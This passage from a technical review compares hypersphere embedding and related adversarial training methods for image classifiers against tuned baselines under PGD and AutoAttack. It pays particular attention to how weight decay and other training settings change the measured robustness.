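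Ma and colleagues also show how large a false gain under PGD can be. Adding label smoothing, which trains a network toward less confident predictions, to standard adversarial training raised accuracy under PGD from 45.32% to 51.15%, but accuracy under margin decomposition fell slightly, from 44.70% to 44.54%. HE's gain under PGD was about as large, and about a point of it remained under the matched attack.

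The larger HE network, with 85.14% clean accuracy, also held up under stronger general-purpose tests. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (Liu, Peng and Tang, 2022) builds an ensemble by repeatedly adding whichever attack fools the most additional images per step of computation. The network's accuracy was 53.68% under this ensemble and 53.74% under AutoAttack, a difference of six images in 10,000. It was 53.75% under a rival method that searches for a separate sequence of attacks for each network.

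These results make it unlikely that AutoAttack greatly overstates the robustness of the HE networks. Neither survey includes the same networks trained the same way without HE, so neither measures the gain from HE.

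## What remains beside tuned and stronger baselines?

PGD-AT with HE scored 53.16% under AutoAttack on a WRN-34-10 and 53.74% on the wider WRN-34-20, which was then a record without extra data. These scores still need a baseline without HE for comparison. Pang and colleagues trained both networks with a weight decay (the penalty on large parameters) of 0.0005.

They cited *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) for that value, a paper that five of the six HE authors wrote. *Bag of Tricks* comes closest to supplying the missing baseline. It retrained PGD-AT and TRADES on the same two architectures and attacked them at the same limit of 8/255.

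### Plain training with the same weight decay

All the networks below had a weight decay of 0.0005. The second row is PGD-AT with two small changes. The activation function is Softplus, a smoothed version of the usual ReLU, and label smoothing of 0.1 spreads a tenth of the target probability over all the classes.

| Training method | WRN-34-10, clean | WRN-34-10, AutoAttack | WRN-34-20, clean | WRN-34-20, AutoAttack |
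|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 86.07% | 52.19% | 86.97% | 53.26% |
| PGD-AT with Softplus and label smoothing | 86.42% | 53.01% | 85.69% | 53.66% |
| PGD-AT with HE | 86.25% | 53.16% | 85.14% | 53.74% |
| TRADES | 85.48% | 53.80% | 86.43% | 54.39% |

HE beat plain PGD-AT by 1.0 point of robust accuracy on the smaller network and 0.5 on the larger one, where its clean accuracy was 1.8 points lower. Against PGD-AT with Softplus and label smoothing, its lead shrank to 15 images out of 10,000 on the smaller network and 8 on the larger. Retrained TRADES beat HE by about 0.65 points on both architectures, so the HE network lost its record within the same year.

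The record was set by a narrow margin in any case. Rice, Wong and Kolter had already published a WRN-34-20, trained with plain PGD-AT and early stopping, that scored 53.42% under AutoAttack.

The table compares results from two papers, whose training schedules may have differed. The main HE experiments ran for 100 epochs and cut the learning rate at epochs 75 and 90. The tuning study ran for 110 epochs, cut the rate at epochs 100 and 105, and kept the checkpoint with the best accuracy under PGD-10. Five TRADES runs with different random seeds averaged 53.94% under AutoAttack with a standard deviation of 0.10, so chance alone probably doesn't explain a one-point gap, but a different schedule might.

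Under RayS, however, which uses only predicted labels, the plain WRN-34-10 did better than the HE network. It kept 60.07% accuracy in the tuning study, against 57.8% for HE. The HE figure comes from 1,000 images and has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so this is weak evidence against HE.

### How much ordinary settings matter

The tuning study was prompted by differences in robustness that early stopping did not seem to fully explain. Benchmarks had found that PGD-AT with early stopping matched almost every method that claimed to improve on it, including TRADES. But the TRADES code also used early stopping, and even without it, the PGD-AT networks of Rice, Wong and Kolter were far more robust than the original ones of Mądry and colleagues.

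Pang and colleagues compared the code and found that TRADES and the new PGD-AT also differed in weight decay, the random starting point of the training attack, and how batch normalization behaved during that attack. They then collected the settings of 21 published methods, of which four used a weight decay of 0.0001, nine used 0.0002 and eight used 0.0005.

These differences look trivial, but they have a large effect on PGD-AT with a WRN-34-10:

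| Weight decay | Clean | PGD-10 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 85.87% | 49.45% | 46.43% |
| 0.0002 | 86.14% | 52.08% | 48.72% |
| 0.0005 | 86.07% | 56.60% | 52.19% |

Clean accuracy hardly changes with weight decay, so tuning on clean images would give no reason to prefer one value. However, robust accuracy under AutoAttack rises by 5.8 points from the smallest value to the largest. For TRADES, raising weight decay from 0.0002 to 0.0005 added between 2.3 and 3.8 points, depending on the architecture and the batch-normalization setting.

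Part of the reason is robust overfitting. With a small weight decay, a network learns faster at first, but its robust accuracy on new images starts to fall sooner. To test whether overfitting explained the whole difference, the same study cut the learning rate at epochs 40 and 45, just before the networks with small weight decay began to overfit. Those networks reached the same clean accuracy as the network with a weight decay of 0.0005 but were still less robust. Slices through the networks' decision boundaries also suggested that the larger value leaves more room between the images and the boundaries.

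Most of the gain from weight decay remains under a stronger attack. Raising weight decay from 0.0002 to 0.0005 added 4.5 points under PGD-10 and 3.5 under AutoAttack. HE added 5.4 points under PGD-20 in its main experiments, but about one point under AutoAttack in the cross-paper comparison above.

In the HE paper, Pang and colleagues give the learning rate, batch size and schedule for the main CIFAR-10 experiments, but not the weight decay. They mention 0.0005 only for the two networks they tested with AutoAttack. If the main experiments used 0.0002, as the TRADES code does, both the plain and the HE networks performed below what the architecture can achieve, and the results don't show how much HE would add to a well-tuned network.

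The effects of HE and weight decay may also overlap, since weight decay limits the logits indirectly and HE fixes the vector lengths in the last layer. If so, HE would help most where weight decay is too small. Testing this would require HE networks trained at each of the three weight decay values, which neither paper includes.

### Early stopping, batch normalization and other settings

Early stopping in adversarial training can mean ending training before robust accuracy starts to fall. The tuning study did this by default for every network, so all its baselines already benefit from it.

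The other is to stop the attack on each training image soon after it succeeds. On the WRN-34-10, one version of this raised clean accuracy from 86.07% to 88.29%. Accuracy fell only from 56.60% to 56.06% under PGD-10, but from 52.19% to 50.19% under AutoAttack, so PGD-10 alone would have understated the loss of robustness.

In train mode, batch normalization uses the mean and variance of the current batch of images and also updates their running averages. In eval mode, it uses the stored averages. The choice arises in adversarial training because each attack step sends another batch through the network. In train mode, the partly optimized adversarial images from each step also update the running averages that the network later uses for testing.

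Switching batch normalization to eval mode during the training attack raised the clean accuracy of six architectures by 0.9 to 1.9 points and changed their AutoAttack scores by between −0.34 and +0.24. For TRADES, the effect on AutoAttack was sometimes larger, reaching 1.1 points in one configuration. So the batch-normalization mode mainly affects clean accuracy, but it can occasionally shift robust accuracy by as much as HE appears to.

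A poor choice of batch size or optimizer can lower robust accuracy by several times the amount that HE adds. Raising the batch size from 128 to 512 without changing the learning rate lowered the WRN-34-10's accuracy under PGD-10 from 56.60% to 50.17%. Multiplying the learning rate by four as well recovered most of the lost accuracy. Switching from the usual optimizer, gradient descent with momentum, to Adam lowered the AutoAttack score from 52.19% to 46.52%. Warming up the learning rate or the perturbation limit made almost no difference.

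Even rounding the perturbation limit changes the results. TRADES on a WRN-34-10 averaged 54.28% at 0.031 and 53.94% at 8/255. That difference of a third of a point was about the same size as the HE network's lead over the early-stopped WRN-34-20 of Rice, Wong and Kolter.

Pang and colleagues did not retrain any network with HE in this study. HE appears only as a leaderboard entry that retrained TRADES outperforms. They noted that poor settings can also hide real improvements, which applies to HE as much as to any other method. The fairest test would have been to add HE to their best TRADES recipe.

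The Tsinghua group trained its MMC network with batches of only 50 images and a weight decay of 0.0001, the smallest of the three values in the study's survey of settings. PGD-AT lost almost six points at that weight decay, so the adversarially trained MMC network's 43.48% under AutoAttack may understate the method. But the PGD-AT network it nearly matched, at 44.04%, was just as poorly tuned. Plain PGD-AT on the same WRN-34-10 architecture gained eight points with better settings, and it is unknown whether the MMC loss would gain as much.

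### HE under AutoAttack in a single study

One of the NeurIPS reviewers had wanted to see TRADES with HE tested under AutoAttack. *Improving Adversarial Robustness with Hypersphere Embedding and Angular-based Regularizations*, a 2023 paper by Olukorede Fakorede and colleagues at Iowa State University, includes that test. It compares PGD-AT and TRADES with and without HE at a perturbation limit of 0.031, using a WRN-34-10 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-100. It also tests the paper's own method, Angular-AT, which adds two penalties to HE.

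| Training method | CIFAR-10, PGD-20 | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, PGD-20 | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 55.96% | 51.80% | 27.72% | 23.89% |
| PGD-AT with HE | 59.36% | 51.65% | 30.63% | 23.55% |
| TRADES | 56.48% | 53.06% | 28.65% | 24.65% |
| TRADES with HE | 61.34% | 52.11% | 31.40% | 24.10% |
| Angular-AT | 64.01% | 52.69% | 33.51% | 25.32% |

In all four comparisons, HE raised accuracy under PGD-20 by 2.8 to 4.9 points but lowered it under AutoAttack. The drops under AutoAttack range from 0.15 points for PGD-AT on CIFAR-10 to 0.95 for TRADES.

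The CIFAR-10 rows are not a controlled comparison, because some of them probably don't come from new training runs. For both PGD-AT with HE and plain TRADES, the clean and PGD-20 accuracies match those in the 2020 HE paper to the second decimal. The HE network may therefore be the original one, with its unstated weight decay, while the plain PGD-AT network had a weight decay of 0.0005. That would put HE at a disadvantage and could explain why the HE network scored 51.65% here but 53.16% in the original AutoAttack test.

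For TRADES, the mismatch is probably reversed. The plain network's figures are old, but those for TRADES with HE are new, which suggests that Fakorede and colleagues trained that network themselves at 0.0005. It still scored almost a point below the plain network and 2.2 points below the retuned TRADES networks, which averaged 54.28% at the same limit.

The HE paper did not use CIFAR-100, so the four networks behind the CIFAR-100 figures are more likely to share their settings. With HE, PGD-AT scored 0.3 points lower and TRADES 0.6 points lower. These differences are small, and the baselines have no error bars. Fakorede and colleagues also kept the scale of 15 and margin of 0.2 that Pang and colleagues had chosen for CIFAR-10, and values better suited to 100 classes might have produced a small gain instead.

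The AutoAttack results therefore put HE's effect between a one-point loss and a one-point gain. The gain comes from comparing two papers, and the losses come from one paper with uneven baselines, so neither is strong enough to show whether HE helps or hurts.

### Penalties on the angles

Angular-AT acts on the angles directly. It trains on attacked images with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{HE}} + \alpha\,(\theta'_y)^2 + \beta\,\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i}\max_{j\neq i}\cos(W_i,W_j)$$

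The first term is HE's cross-entropy on scaled cosines, here with a scale of 15 and no margin. In the second, θ′_y is the angle, in radians, between the attacked image's feature and its own class weight. The third penalizes the cosine between each of the L class weights and its nearest neighbor among them. The group chose α = 0.55 and β = 0.48 after trying several values.

The squared angle resembles the MMC loss in that both penalize the squared distance between a feature and its class's reference point, but with the squared angle, the network learns the reference points and only direction matters. The squared angle also addresses the weakness that led Pang and colleagues to m-HE, the cosine's shrinking gradient for features far past the boundary. The gradient of the squared angle instead grows by two-thirds between 90 and 150 degrees.

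The penalty on the class weights is smallest when the weights form a regular simplex, the same arrangement as the Max-Mahalanobis centers. With ten classes, its minimum is −1/9.

The group switched the two penalties on separately for CIFAR-10:

| Training loss (WRN-34-10) | PGD-500 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| HE without a margin | 62.34% | 50.97% |
| With the squared angle | 61.52% | 53.10% |
| With the penalty on class weights | 63.37% | 51.15% |
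| With both | 63.28% | 52.69% |

The squared angle raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 2.1 points, while repeated runs differed by only 0.2 to 0.3 points. Spreading the class weights raised it by 0.2 points on its own, which is within that variation, and lowered it by 0.4 points when added to the squared angle. This fits the earlier result for the MMC loss, where gathering the features helped more than spacing the centers equally. The class weights may also have been well spread already, so that a penalty for spreading them had little effect, but Fakorede and colleagues did not report the angles between them.

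They kept both penalties because spreading the class weights made up for a loss under PGD. This was a poor choice, because the squared angle alone did better under AutoAttack, which gives a tighter upper bound on robust accuracy. PGD is a poor measure of HE's robustness. All four networks stayed above 61% after 500 PGD steps, but AutoAttack lowered each of them by 8 to 12 points.

Under AutoAttack, the best of the four scored 1.3 points above plain PGD-AT, about level with the older TRADES network at 53.06%. It was still more than a point behind the retuned TRADES networks of the same architecture and limit. The angular penalties did slightly better on CIFAR-100, where Angular-AT scored 25.32%, 1.4 points above PGD-AT and 0.7 above TRADES. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, the group reported gains for HE and Angular-AT, but only under PGD and a C&W attack.

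### Gains from other directions

Other changes to adversarial training have raised AutoAttack scores more than HE has. Adversarial weight perturbation, which Wu, Xia and Wang introduced in 2020, perturbs the network's parameters as well as the images at each training step. This trains the network to keep its loss low throughout a small neighborhood around its current parameters.

By January 2022, that method had 56.17% accuracy under AutoAttack on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks defenses by this measure. Liu and colleagues list it among the leading CIFAR-10 entries of that time. The HE network had 53.74%, which was 2.4 points lower, though its clean accuracy was almost the same (85.14%, compared with 85.36% for the leading method). The retuned TRADES network had 54.39% under AutoAttack.

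Networks trained on more data scored higher, as the sample-complexity argument behind the MMC loss would predict. In 2019, Carmon and colleagues added unlabeled images to the CIFAR-10 training set, and their network scored 59.53%. The best entry in January 2022, by Rebuffi and colleagues, scored 66.58%, almost 13 points above the HE network. These networks differ in more than one respect, so the gaps between them don't measure the effect of any single change.

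Doubling the network's width, from WRN-34-10 to WRN-34-20, had a smaller effect. It raised AutoAttack accuracy by 1.1 points for tuned PGD-AT and by about 0.6 points for both TRADES and PGD-AT with HE.

Neither the 2020 HE paper nor the 2023 paper combines HE with weight perturbation or extra data, so it is unclear whether HE's gains would carry over to these stronger methods. HE's gains with FreeAT and FastAT also lack AutoAttack results. In the tuning study, the plain versions of these two methods scored 45.66% and 44.06% with a weight decay of 0.0005, and a fair test of HE on CIFAR-10 would use these as baselines. ImageNet has no such baselines, since Pang and colleagues tuned only on CIFAR-10 and warn that their findings may not apply to other datasets.

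Small gains also tend to overlap. In the tuning study, Softplus alone raised the AutoAttack score of the WRN-34-10 by 0.5 points and label smoothing of 0.2 raised it by 0.8, but together they raised it by only 0.7. HE may overlap with label smoothing in the same way, since both limit how confident the network can become. HE could overlap less with weight perturbation, because weight perturbation acts on the parameters of every layer while HE changes only the last layer.
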